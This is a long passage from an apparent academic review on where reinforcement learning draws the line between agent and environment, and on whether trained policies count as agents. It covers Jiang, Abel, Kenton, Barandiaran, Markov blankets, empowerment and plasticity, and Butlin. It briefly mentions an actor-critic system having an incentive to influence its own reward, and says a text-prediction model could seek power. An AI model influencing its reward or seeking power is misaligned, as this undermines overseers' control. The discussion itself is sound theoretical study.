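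The drawn path is weak evidence about memory, however, because the experimenters put it there, giving the learner directions it had never worked out for itself. The fading trail is a better test, and its effect was smaller. Martin and colleagues count it as memory because a learner with 256 weights and a trail did better than one with 400 weights and no trail. But the learner with 400 weights also did worse than one with 256 weights and no trail, so it was a weak baseline. With 256 weights each, the trail added about 760 visits to the goal, and the standard errors of the two averages were about 280 and 450.

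Random paths and geometric landmarks also helped some learners, so the benefit cannot come only from following a path to the goal. Distinctive marks may make locations easier to tell apart.

In slides for a talk with the same title, Martin (2026) bases the argument for external memory on two assumptions: that reaching a given goal takes a fixed amount of capacity, and that all of this capacity comes from either the agent or the environment. On these assumptions, if an agent reaches the goal with less capacity of its own, the environment must have supplied the rest. The first assumption is doubtful, because a drawn path may simplify the task and so reduce the total capacity it requires.

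Suppose the trail works as memory. A designer could redraw the boundary to include the trail in the RL agent, which would give the agent a larger memory and no external one. Erasing the trail would reduce visits to the goal by the same amount under both descriptions, because the trail's effect depends on the whole system. But whether the agent itself remembers depends on what the designer counts as the agent.

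Philosophers have debated a similar question about where a person's mind ends. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined two people going to a museum. Inga remembers the address, and Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does the same job for Otto that memory does for Inga and should count as part of his mind. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa replied that being closely connected to a thinking process does not make something part of it.

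Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that reinforcement learning can sidestep this objection. They treat an action's value as the product of features, which represent how the environment appears, and weights, which represent what the agent values. A notebook among the features can contribute to this product in the same way as a memory among the weights. Adams and Aizawa could accept this and still deny that the notebook does any thinking. A designer can include a notebook in an RL agent without taking a side, because being an agent in RL does not imply having a mind.

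### When the environment learns too

The boundary has further effects when several learners share a task. Imagine two robots that have to get through a locked door. From one robot's point of view, the other is part of the environment, so the environment changes whenever the other robot learns something. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, writes the first robot's environment in episode *e* as an average over what its partner might do:

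$$P_e(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{b} \mu_e(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

Here *a* is the first robot's action, *b* is its partner's action, and μₑ is the partner's policy in episode *e*. The rules of the shared task, represented by *P* on the right, stay fixed. The left side changes only because the partner's policy changes.

Malenfant calls the steps common to every successful run the invariant core. For a robot working alone, the core might be "find the key, reach the door, open the door", and a robot that has learned these steps can keep using them. If a partner learns to fetch the key, however, some of the first robot's successful runs no longer include finding it. That step then drops out of the core, even if the partner fetches the key in only one run out of a thousand.

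A "variation budget" measures the total change. For each pair of successive episodes, it adds the largest change in the probabilities of the next state to the largest change in average reward. Suppose the chance that the partner has brought the key rises from 0.2 to 0.7, so the chance that it has not falls from 0.8 to 0.3. These changes add up to 1, so the budget grows by 1 if no other situation changes more and rewards stay the same. Malenfant also proves that a step found in most, but not necessarily all, successful runs stays common for at least a certain number of episodes. Halving the partner's learning rate roughly doubles that number.

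The line stays around the first robot throughout while the behavior of everything outside it changes, although Malenfant describes this as drift in the boundary. A designer could also describe the same two machines by drawing the line around both, which would make them a single learner that chooses pairs of actions in an environment that does not drift.

Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, proposes that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control over its environment and understands it better. In the bioreactor, for example, the RL agent can at first only set the heaters and observe the resulting temperature. Once it has learned to reach any temperature quickly and reliably, a designer could treat "bring the vat to 37 degrees" as an action. The vat would be no different, but a planner could now choose temperatures, which were previously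 only observations, and leave the heater settings to the learned skill.

### Relative or unreal

The dependence of *Q*\* on where the boundary is drawn does not make it unreal. Once the boundary is fixed, everyone who calculates *Q*\* correctly gets the same answer. Similarly, a passenger walking through a moving train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and both are real.

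A statement about *Q*\* that specifies the boundary is also true under every description. In the coin game, a player who cannot see the coin can win at most 0.9 on average, and a player who can see it can win 1, regardless of how anyone labels the parts of the game. But "the best the agent can do" is ambiguous without specifying what the agent observes.

The comparison with speed is imperfect because converting optimal values can mean solving the problem again, while converting the passenger's speed requires only the speed of the train. In the example with contexts A and B, averaging the fine values of 1 and 0 gives the correct coarse value of 0.5. Averaging fails in the coin game. The optimal value for a player who sees the coin is 1 however it lands, so the average is also 1, but a player who cannot see the coin can win only 0.9.

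Some boundaries are also more useful than others. It is a physical fact that Jiang's learner responds identically in contexts A and B, so the coarse description is enough to predict how much reward it will get. An engineer deciding whether to give the learner a better sensor needs the fine description, which includes the difference between A and B that the learner misses. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) describes such boundaries as conceptual lines people draw around relatively connected and stable parts. It adds that in a program written as one long series of instructions, it may be unclear which code is the agent. How connected and stable the parts are is a fact about the system that can favor some lines over others without singling out one.

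When making claims about trained systems, it helps to distinguish a number inside the machine from what that number is supposed to measure. Jiang's learner outputs 0.5 under every description, but whether 0.5 is a mistake depends on the boundary. Someone using the fine description might say that the learner wrongly believes context A is worth 0.5, while someone using the coarse description would find no error. They would agree on every output and reward, so further observation of the learner's behavior would not settle their disagreement.

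*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2025) argues that agency itself is relative in a similar way. That claim does not follow from Jiang's result, which concerns the values and policies of an agent that is already specified.

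## Whether the line can be discovered or only chosen

A thermostat measures a room's temperature and switches a heater on or off. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues use this example to argue that agency is relative. They say that whether a thermostat is an agent depends on a set of choices that someone must make first. They call this set a reference frame.

They start from a definition of minimal agency adapted from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's *Defining Agency* (2009). A system has agency if a boundary separates it from its surroundings, if it is the source of its own actions, if it has a goal, and if it adjusts its behavior in pursuit of that goal. Abel and colleagues argue that each condition depends on a prior choice. For a thermostat, the choices might look like this:

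| Condition | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The box on the wall | The box, the wiring and the heater |
| Source of action | The thermostat switches the heater | The resident who turned the dial does |
| Goal | It aims to keep the room at 20 degrees | A metal strip bends and closes a circuit |
| Adaptivity | Its output changes with the temperature | Its rule for switching never changes |

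For the boundary, they cite Jiang's result that optimal values change with where the line is drawn, and the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a stick in a person's hand, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. For the source of action, they contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. The wall moves, but the energy came from elsewhere. Telling such cases apart requires someone to choose a list of possible causes.

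Abel and colleagues base their argument about goals on a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. An observer could call this the thermostat's goal, just as one could say that a rock's goal is to roll downhill. If anything with an output can have a goal in this sense, some further principle has to separate meaningful goals from empty ones, and Abel and colleagues regard the choice of principle as arbitrary.

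They conclude that agency, which combines these conditions, is itself frame-dependent. They describe the argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of a reference frame and a proof to later work.

Even if each condition for agency varies between frames, the combination may not. A rock might count as adaptive in some frames, but if it isn't the source of its own motion in any frame, it is never an agent. An answer can also require a frame without changing from one frame to another. A surveyor needs coordinates to calculate the distance between two church towers, but any accurate set of coordinates gives the same distance. To prove that agency varies with the frame, one needs a system that is an agent in one reasonable frame and not in another. The thermostat may be such a system, but a person walking to a shop is probably an agent in every reasonable frame.

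The choice of boundary also seems different in kind from the other choices. If one person asks about the thermostat and another asks about the thermostat plus the heater, they are asking about different things, so their answers could differ without conflicting. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their argument does not rest on the boundary alone. That leaves the question of whether anything in the world could settle the other choices.

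### An experiment that looks for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test: an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A company that sets prices to maximize profit would set different ones if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

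Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. The causal diagram has three variables:

$$D \rightarrow X \rightarrow U$$

*D* is the mouse's choice, *X* is where it ends up, and *U* is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese with probability

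$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

An experimenter can now change the ice or the location of the cheese, give the mouse many trials to learn the new conditions, and see which way it goes:

| *p* | *q* | Chance of cheese going right | Chance going left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
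| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |

A mouse that follows the last column is adapting to the consequences of its choice, but one that went right every time would fail the test because it would not be adapting to them.

The experimenter can also find out what the mouse wants by cutting links in the diagram. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese. No such cut stops the mouse from responding to the cheese, because nothing in the diagram comes after the cheese. The procedure therefore labels *U* as the goal and *D* as the decision.

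Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. One is that every agent chooses optimally whatever the experimenter changes, but real animals and programs do so only approximately. The procedure does not always find an agent. If *X* causes *Y* and *Y* causes *Z*, but neither relationship adapts to changes in the other, it labels no variable as a decision.

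An installed thermostat fails the test. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. The test gives a definite answer for each system, but someone still has to choose which system to test.

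The labels also depend on which variables go into the diagram. In another example, a blueprint determines how a thermometer turns out, and the thermometer determines whether the reading is correct. Three people who include different variables get different labels:

| Variables included | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
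| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

Kenton and colleagues conclude that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the frame, and Abel and colleagues rely on this for their premise about the source of action. Their premise is stronger, because it holds that one plausible choice of variables can reveal an agent where another shows none. All three of these diagrams contain something chosen for the sake of something else, and all three can be true, since the designer drew a blueprint to get a thermometer and wanted the thermometer for its readings. An agent would vanish from a diagram that left out everything it affects, but its absence from that diagram would not show that there was no agent.

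Kenton and colleagues show that changing the level of detail can have a larger effect. Their example is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring. In a detailed diagram, the procedure finds two agents. The actor's goal is a high estimate from the critic, and the critic's goal is an accurate estimate. In a coarser diagram, it finds one agent, which has an incentive to influence the reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both diagrams as accurate, so the system as a whole could count as pursuing reward even though neither of its parts does.

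The procedure makes mistakes when its assumptions fail. If a person and a robot share exactly the same goal, it labels them as a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues consider wrong. To call this a mistake, they must already have some idea of where one agent ends and another begins that did not come from the procedure. The experiments do establish how behavior depends on consequences. For example, they can show whether the mouse turns around when the cheese moves, and that result is the same whatever the experimenter calls the mouse.

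### Systems that make their own boundary

Barandiaran and colleagues look for systems that separate themselves from their surroundings. They argue that an observer can't supply an agent's boundary, because the observer is also an agent and would need another observer to supply its own boundary, and so on without end.

A living cell sets its own boundary, because its network of chemical reactions produces and repairs its parts, including the membrane that holds the reactions together. A desk, a lamp and a computer, by contrast, form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. The parts of a clock are physically connected, but what belongs to the clock still depends on people who want to know the time. Barandiaran and colleagues think that robots, too, usually count as agents only because people treat them as agents.

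Their criterion for an individual does not mention agents or observers. It requires a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would tend to run down in isolation. The environment consists of the outside processes that affect this network and are affected by it.

An individual must also be the active source of what it does. This is difficult to define in terms of energy or cause, because a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind, and a diver in midair obeys the same physics as someone who fell off the cliff. Barandiaran and colleagues' solution is that an agent can change the conditions under which it interacts with its surroundings. They write the interaction as

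$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q$$

*S* is the state of the system, *E* is the state of the environment, and *Q* is the set of conditions governing how they affect each other. The first two equations treat the system and the environment alike. The third distinguishes them by having the system change one of the conditions, *p*, during some period *T*. The diver does this by jumping, which replaces solid ground with free fall.

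Finally, the activity must serve a norm that comes from the system itself. Barandiaran and colleagues apply all three requirements to a series of cases:

| Case | An individual? | Active source? | Serves its own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
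| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming toward food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

(The verdict on the tremor concerns only that movement. The same person is an agent when reaching for a cup.)

A thermostat would fail the first requirement, that an agent produce its own boundary, because a factory made it and it cannot repair itself. Its target of 20 degrees also matters only to the residents. Abel and colleagues expect agency to remain frame-dependent however one settles the details of the definition, but the thermostat becomes a borderline case only if one drops the boundary requirement.

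Even with the criterion of mutual dependence, some choices about where to draw the line remain. A spider makes its web, the web supplies the spider with food, and without the spider the web falls apart. By this criterion the web seems to be part of the individual, which few people would expect. Barandiaran and colleagues also allow one body to contain several self-maintaining systems, such as its metabolism and its immune system. Applying their criterion would then give several lines, and a biologist would still have to say which one a question was about.

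None of these lines needs to match the one in reinforcement learning. Sutton and Barto put an animal's muscles in the environment, while the boundary an animal maintains for itself encloses its muscles. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, so a machine could be an agent. It would have to sustain itself, which the formal role of RL agent does not require.

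### Markov blankets

Other researchers have looked for the boundary in statistics. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. The Markov blanket of a variable is the smallest set of other variables that makes all the rest irrelevant to predicting it. If *Z* is inside the blanket, *S* is outside and *B* is the blanket itself, then

$$p(Z, S \mid B) = p(Z \mid B)\,p(S \mid B)$$

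A variable's Markov blanket contains its direct causes, its direct effects, and any other direct causes of those effects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the idea, which simplifies calculations about a variable because they can ignore everything outside its blanket.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have given the blanket a much larger role in the free energy principle, a mathematical framework meant to cover life, perception and action. In this literature, the blanket often stands for the actual boundary of an organism. In a 2013 simulation, Friston let particles interact until they formed a clump, labeled the eight most densely connected ones "internal", and traced their blanket. These blanket particles surrounded the internal ones much like a cell membrane.

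Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object that this confuses a model with the system it describes. Friston's analysis used only the electrochemical interactions between particles and left out the other forces in the simulation. It also had to assume how many particles were internal. The particles affected only their near neighbors, so it is not surprising that the blanket formed a ring. Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be physical boundaries. They argue that the success of Pearl blankets as a statistical tool is not evidence that Friston blankets exist.

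They use the knee-jerk reflex to illustrate the problem. A doctor's hammer makes neurons in the spine fire, and the leg moves. A command from the patient's brain can also make the neurons fire, and another person could move the leg by kicking it. If the brain's command is "internal", its blanket includes the hammer, because the hammer and the command both act on the spinal neurons. If the spinal neurons are internal, the blanket includes the hammer and the kick. Neither blanket resembles the patient's skin, and each is defined only after someone has chosen what is internal.

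The driving example has the same problem. Suppose we could record everything that passes between a driver's brain and body, and that nothing else links the two. Given that record, knowing more about the brain would not help predict anything outside it. The same is true of a record of everything that passes between the driver's body and the car. Both lines separate an inside from an outside statistically, so we cannot use statistical separation to decide which one marks the edge of the agent.

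Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the distinction but see a continuum between treating blankets as useful tools and treating them as real boundaries. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that even if one accepts Friston blankets, they do not achieve what their supporters want. In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), Beck and Ramstead try to discover boundaries from data about how a system changes over time. This improves on picking an inside by hand, but the results still depend on what someone measured and on the type of model. According to *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), their detection algorithm assumes that the system follows linear equations with normally distributed noise. That paper also treats the step from a statistical blanket to a physical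 surface as an interpretation that the technical derivations do not need.

### Swapping the two sides

A result by Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, makes it difficult to identify the agent by how information flows between the two sides. They define an agent as a function that takes the history so far and gives a probability for each possible action, and an environment as a function that takes the history and gives a probability for each possible observation. Neither definition mentions reward. Swapping the words "action" and "observation" turns the can-collecting robot's decision component into the environment, and the office and the rest of the robot into the agent.

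Empowerment is the influence of an agent's actions on what it later observes, and plasticity is the influence of its observations on what it later does. Abel and colleagues measure both with a generalized form of directed information. The standard form adds up, over time, how much one sequence *X* reveals about each new item in another sequence *Y*, beyond what the past of *Y* already reveals:

$$I(X_{1:n} \to Y_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X_{1:i};\, Y_i \mid Y_{1:i-1})$$

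Suppose a robot sets a switch up or down at random, and a lamp is on whenever the switch is up. The robot's empowerment is then one bit per step. If the wire is cut, it is zero. From the lamp's side, the same bit measures how much the lamp responds to the robot, which is the lamp's plasticity. Abel and colleagues prove that this holds for any agent λ and environment *e*:

$$\mathfrak{E}(\lambda) = \mathfrak{P}(e), \qquad \mathfrak{P}(\lambda) = \mathfrak{E}(e)$$

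Here 𝔈 is empowerment and 𝔓 is plasticity. In a poker game between Alice and Bob, for example, Alice's influence on Bob equals Bob's responsiveness to Alice.

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. By their result, whenever the robot meets this standard, its environment does too. The standard can therefore distinguish systems that interact from systems that don't, but not an agent from its surroundings.

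Under this definition, the same machine can also count as an agent or not depending on where the boundary is drawn. Abel and colleagues show that an agent's plasticity is always zero in a deterministic environment, where the history so far completely determines the next observation. For example, a robot might always start from the same place in a predictable maze. Its camera adds random specks to the picture, and it steers by the picture but sometimes turns at random. If the camera is part of the environment, the specks are observations that affect the robot's turns, so its plasticity is above zero and it counts as an agent. If the camera is part of the robot, the environment is only the predictable maze, so the robot's plasticity is zero and it does not count as an agent. This is a cleaner case of frame-dependence than the thermostat, because the definition of agency stays fixed and only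 the boundary moves. Abel and colleagues suggest that plasticity would not be zero in such cases if it measured the influence of observations on an agent's memory or beliefs rather than on its actions.

These measures can also miss the pursuit of a goal. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on measuring agency in AI systems, distinguishes the influence an agent could have from the influence it actually has. It notes that in a simulated maze containing cheese, an agent that loves cheese would always have an actual empowerment of zero. If the agent's preference fixes what it does, its actions never vary and so carry no information, even if it reliably gets the cheese.

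Reward distinguishes the two sides, but only because the designer has specified a number that one side's choices are supposed to increase. Even without reward, the tests proposed by Kenton and by Barandiaran pick out real differences. A robot that was still learning could start searching another floor if people began leaving their cans there, but the office would not rearrange itself to achieve anything if the robot changed its route. Swapping the names "agent" and "environment" would not change either fact. In poker, Kenton's test would correctly find an agent on each side, since Alice and Bob would each adapt to a change in the other's play.

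### Why relative does not mean arbitrary

The choices that make up a reference frame can be necessary without being arbitrary, although *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, by Abel and colleagues, repeatedly describes them as arbitrary. A train passenger's speed depends on a frame too, and it is not arbitrary. The laws of motion work equally well from the platform and from a steadily moving train, but some ways of describing a system as an agent work much better than others, which is a reason to prefer those frames.

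The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance suggests a way to compare frames. Someone who takes this stance predicts a system's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Dennett contrasts this with the physical stance, which relies on the system's physical properties, and the design stance, which relies on how it was designed to work. Abel and colleagues accept that the intentional stance could become a principle for choosing frames by how well they predict or explain, but leave comparing such principles to later research.

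Saying that the broken thermostat "wants the room at 20 degrees" predicts nothing beyond what "its output is always 20" predicts. Attributing that goal to a working thermostat is somewhat useful, because a visitor who knows nothing about the wiring can use it to predict that opening a window will turn on the heater. Attributing a goal to a person walking to a shop is much more useful. If a street is closed, the person will probably take another, which would be extremely hard to predict from the chemistry of their muscles. People who favor different frames can therefore test them on new situations.

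Good predictions do not prove that a system has a goal. Kenton and colleagues criticize a related proposal by Orseau, McGill and Legg, which counts a system as an agent if its behavior can be described more briefly in terms of an objective. A single yes-or-no choice is too short to compress, so a system that makes only one might not qualify even if it has a goal. The rock in the pipe might qualify, because it behaves as if it aimed to stop the water. Widening the pipe would show that it has no such aim, since the rock would not adjust to keep the water blocked. Different goals can also produce the same behavior, so even the frame that predicts best may not determine which goal a system has.

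How useful a frame is depends on who is using it. Someone who could track every molecule in the shopper's body would not need to mention the shop. But once we specify what the observer knows, how much they can calculate and what they want to predict, experiments can show which frame works better.

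## Whether a trained policy is an agent

Experiments could show whether treating a particular trained policy as an agent helps predict what it will do. Reinforcement learning researchers rarely wait for such evidence, because their field calls every policy it trains an agent. In *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, Alex Turner points out that this usage is older than the systems people now worry about. It appears in the 1995 first edition of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, so researchers did not adopt it after studying what large neural networks learn.

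The label has since spread to language models. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2025) describes all the leading ones as RL agents that training keeps close to a "base policy", a model that only predicts text. That is correct in the formal sense, but it does not show whether such a model plans or has goals.

Turner would rather ask which training methods make a given neural network more likely to plan internally. Answering "reinforcement learning, because it trains agents" only repeats the label. As independent evidence, Turner notes that reinforcement learning works well for games and robots, that it can strengthen behavior nobody could demonstrate (such as a simulated robot's backflip), and that a policy's current behavior often determines what it trains on next, but considers all of this weak. The brain seems to use something like reinforcement learning, and people sometimes plan,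 which Turner counts as some evidence. Turner leans toward thinking that reinforcement learning combines a model's existing abilities into the pursuit of goals, but adds that a model trained only to predict text could seek power too.

Commenters on *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* disagreed about whether reinforcement learning is especially likely to produce agents. One argued that it is, because reward is sparse. Text prediction corrects a model at every token, while a game may give no points for hundreds of moves. To get any reward, a policy has to learn steps that lead to it only later, and an internal representation of a goal may help. Another commenter pointed to direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of answers that someone has already compared. Researchers don't usually class it as reinforcement learning, but in theory it has the same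 optimal solution as reinforcement learning from human feedback, so it would be odd if only one of them produced agents. The two arguments are compatible, because the first concerns long tasks, while training on human feedback typically scores a single answer.

Another comment was that a policy is only a mathematical function, so it can't be an agent any more than a printed recipe can be a cook. The question is whether a running system that carries out the policy is an agent, and "policy" below means such a system.

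### The learner's claim to the title

A reviewer of *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* agreed that Turner had a valid point but thought Turner took it too far, partly because the essay never defines an agent. The reviewer proposed that an agent learns models of its environment, uses them to plan toward a goal, and carries out the plans. The learning algorithm fits this definition better than the policy it produces. In the can-collecting robot, the algorithm tries actions, observes their results and fills in the table. The table is the plan, which the robots sold to customers then carry out. Algorithms that never build an explicit model of the environment fit the definition less well. A trained policy would meet it alone only if it could learn about a new environment while running, with its weights fixed.

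Some systems seem to solve new tasks without changing any weights, by using a record of what they have observed and done. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini et al., 2025) reviews these systems. In one well-known experiment, researchers at DeepMind recorded reinforcement learning algorithms during training and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the recordings. They concluded that the transformer had itself learned to do reinforcement learning. *Caution when interpreting Deepmind's In-context RL paper* disputes that interpretation. A network trained on many recordings of improving algorithms might use its own rewards to work out what to do next, or it might recognize a familiar type of task and continue as such recordings usually do. Testing it on tasks that reward behavior found in none of the recordings would help to distinguish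 these explanations.

The reviewer's other definition, based only on performance, is that an agent pursues a goal effectively in a wide variety of environments it doesn't know in advance. A fixed policy may do badly by this standard. Biedenkapp (2026) observes that learned policies often fail in conditions that differ from their training, despite impressive results in games and robotics. A system that is still learning has a better chance of adapting, though the reviewer notes that it can also fail if its algorithm handles change poorly.

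Reinforcement learning has no agreed definition of an agent that would settle whether a trained policy is one. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) suggests trying to name one standard mathematical model of an environment and one of an agent. The Markov decision process is an obvious answer for the environment, but there is no obvious answer for the agent. A particular algorithm such as Q-learning is too specific, because an agent might run a different one. A function from histories to action probabilities is general enough, but every policy is such a function, so under this definition every policy is an agent and calling one an agent adds no information about it.

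Abel and colleagues also criticize their field for treating learning as a search that ends once it finds a solution. On that view, a frozen policy is the natural end product. They would like researchers to study learning as continual adaptation more. If learning is continual adaptation, a frozen policy looks more like a snapshot of an agent.

### Dretske's bird and an image classifier

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, defends the field's usage. The claim concerns minimal agency, which requires no emotions or reflection on one's motives. Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that an action is behavior governed by thought. For an output to be an action, Dretske required three things:

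1. An internal state of the system correlates with some feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce that output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

Suppose a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system enters a certain state whenever a red pellet is in view, and the bird gradually learns to peck when in that state. This connection formed because the state occurred when red pellets were present. Dretske concluded that the state now represents red pellets, which makes it in effect a simple belief that one is there, and that the bird pecks because of what the state represents.

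A thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with temperature, but a manufacturer set up the connection. Dretske's own example was the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change color at the height of summer. Evolution set up that connection. Neither the thermostat nor the plant learned anything, so neither acts. Daniel Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should make this difference when evolution and design can produce the same arrangement. Butlin grants Dretske the learning requirement but admits that fully justifying it would take more argument.

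Butlin argues that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, it assigns each category a probability for a given picture, and an algorithm then uses the correct label to adjust the network's weights so that label is more likely next time. Eventually, pictures of pandas produce a characteristic pattern of activity inside the network, which leads to the output "panda". Training preserved the link between the pattern and the output because the pattern correlates with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but Butlin thinks it isn't an agent, because it has a function, as a heart does, without pursuing any goal.

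A supporter of Dretske's theory could accept AlexNet as a very simple agent. To reject this conclusion, Butlin needs to identify a difference between AlexNet and the bird that matters for agency.

### Learning to use one's effects

Butlin finds the difference by comparing AlexNet with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games at a human level from the screen pixels and the score. When AlexNet classifies a picture, its answer has no effect on which picture comes next, and the feedback gives the correct answer. DQN's moves affect which screens come next, and its only feedback is the change in score, even though a move that scores nothing may be necessary for scoring later.

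DQN handles this with Q-learning, which keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the return from each action in each state. After every move, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of an error:

$$\text{error} = R + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

Here *R* is the reward just received, and *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is the estimate for the best action in the new state. In a small invented game, the player can take a coin, which gives 1 point and ends the game, or pick up a key, which gives no points but lets the player open a door for 10. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each adjustment covers half the error. The first time the program picks up the key, the error is 0, so the estimate for the key stays at 0. Opening the door then gives an error of 10, so the estimate for the door rises to 5. The next time the program picks up the key, the error is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the estimate for the key rises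 to 2.25. The estimate for the coin can never exceed 1, so after two rounds the program prefers the key, even though picking it up gives no points.

Butlin calls such behavior instrumental and makes it the mark of agency. An agent must respond differently to different inputs, at least some of the time, and learning must be part of what led it to do so. The process that shaped its responses must also be sensitive to instrumental value. This means that information about how outputs lead from one input to the next influences it, and that it functions to bring about more of some kind of feedback over a whole episode. Butlin's verdicts on particular systems follow from these requirements:

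| System | Where its behavior comes from | Agent? |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Correction after each picture | No |
| DQN | Credit for points, passed back to earlier moves | Yes |
| R-Max, a model-based learner | Learned tables of what each action leads to, used to look several steps ahead | Yes |
| Monte Carlo control | Averages of the total reward that followed each action | Yes |
| Planner with a model supplied by a programmer | Calculation, with no learning | No |
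| Bandit learner | Experience of which of several levers pays best, in a setting that never changes | Generally not |
| DQN, frozen after training | The same learning as before | Yes |
| Supervised copy of DQN | Correction toward DQN's move in each situation | No |
| Language model trained only on text | Correction after each word | No |

Butlin's most lenient positive verdict is on Monte Carlo control, which never represents which state an action leads to. It just records the total reward that follows each action, so actions that lead to high rewards later have high recorded totals. Butlin accepts this as sensitivity to instrumental value.

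The same answer applies to the language model, even though in use every word it writes becomes part of its next input. During training, the next words came from a fixed body of text, whatever the model had predicted, so it could not have learned to choose a word for the sake of what that word would make possible later. Butlin adds that such a model could still supply much of what an agent needs. A chatbot that can predict how a person will respond to each possible reply would need only a way to evaluate the resulting conversations and choose its replies accordingly.

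### A history of the right kind

On Butlin's account, whether a system is an agent depends on its past. Butlin begins with actions, defined as outputs with the right kind of cause. DQN's moves are random at the start of training, so learning explains none of them. DQN becomes an agent gradually as learning comes to explain more of what it does, and it remains one after its weights stop changing. Butlin prefers this account to defining agents as systems able to learn to act for later benefits, which would make DQN an agent before training but not after engineers froze it. The reviewer of Turner's essay, unlike Butlin, would deny that a frozen DQN is an agent unless it can still learn from its recent inputs.

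A system's history can explain why its behavior counts as right or wrong. A heart's function is to pump blood because hearts spread through natural selection by pumping blood, so a heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning. Learning also preserves things because of their effects. But persisting because of an effect isn't enough to create a function. A leak in a gas hose may last because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it, but poisoning people isn't the leak's function. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in holding that natural selection and learning from feedback do create functions. Having a goal requires more, because a function can belong to one part of a system, such as a set of weights that detects pandas, while a goal belongs to a whole system that learned to produce sequences of outputs for the sake of later reward. A frozen DQN that throws away the key has made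 a mistake by the standard its training created.

The supervised copy is a hard case for this view. Suppose engineers record DQN's move in every possible situation and train a second network to reproduce the moves. The two programs play identically, but on Butlin's account only the original acts. Butlin explains that instrumental value affected only where the copy's training data came from, and that the copy's own learning was insensitive to it.

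An engineer could also copy the file of DQN's weights and run the copy. Copying a file, like imitation, is insensitive to instrumental value, which matters to the copy only because of where the file came from. If the copy inherits DQN's agency, it is hard to see why the imitation doesn't. If the copy doesn't, hardly any AI product is an agent, since companies sell copies. Butlin could reply that copying preserves the mechanism that the original learning built, while imitation builds a new one that gives the same outputs. The history would then matter mainly because it produced the mechanism.

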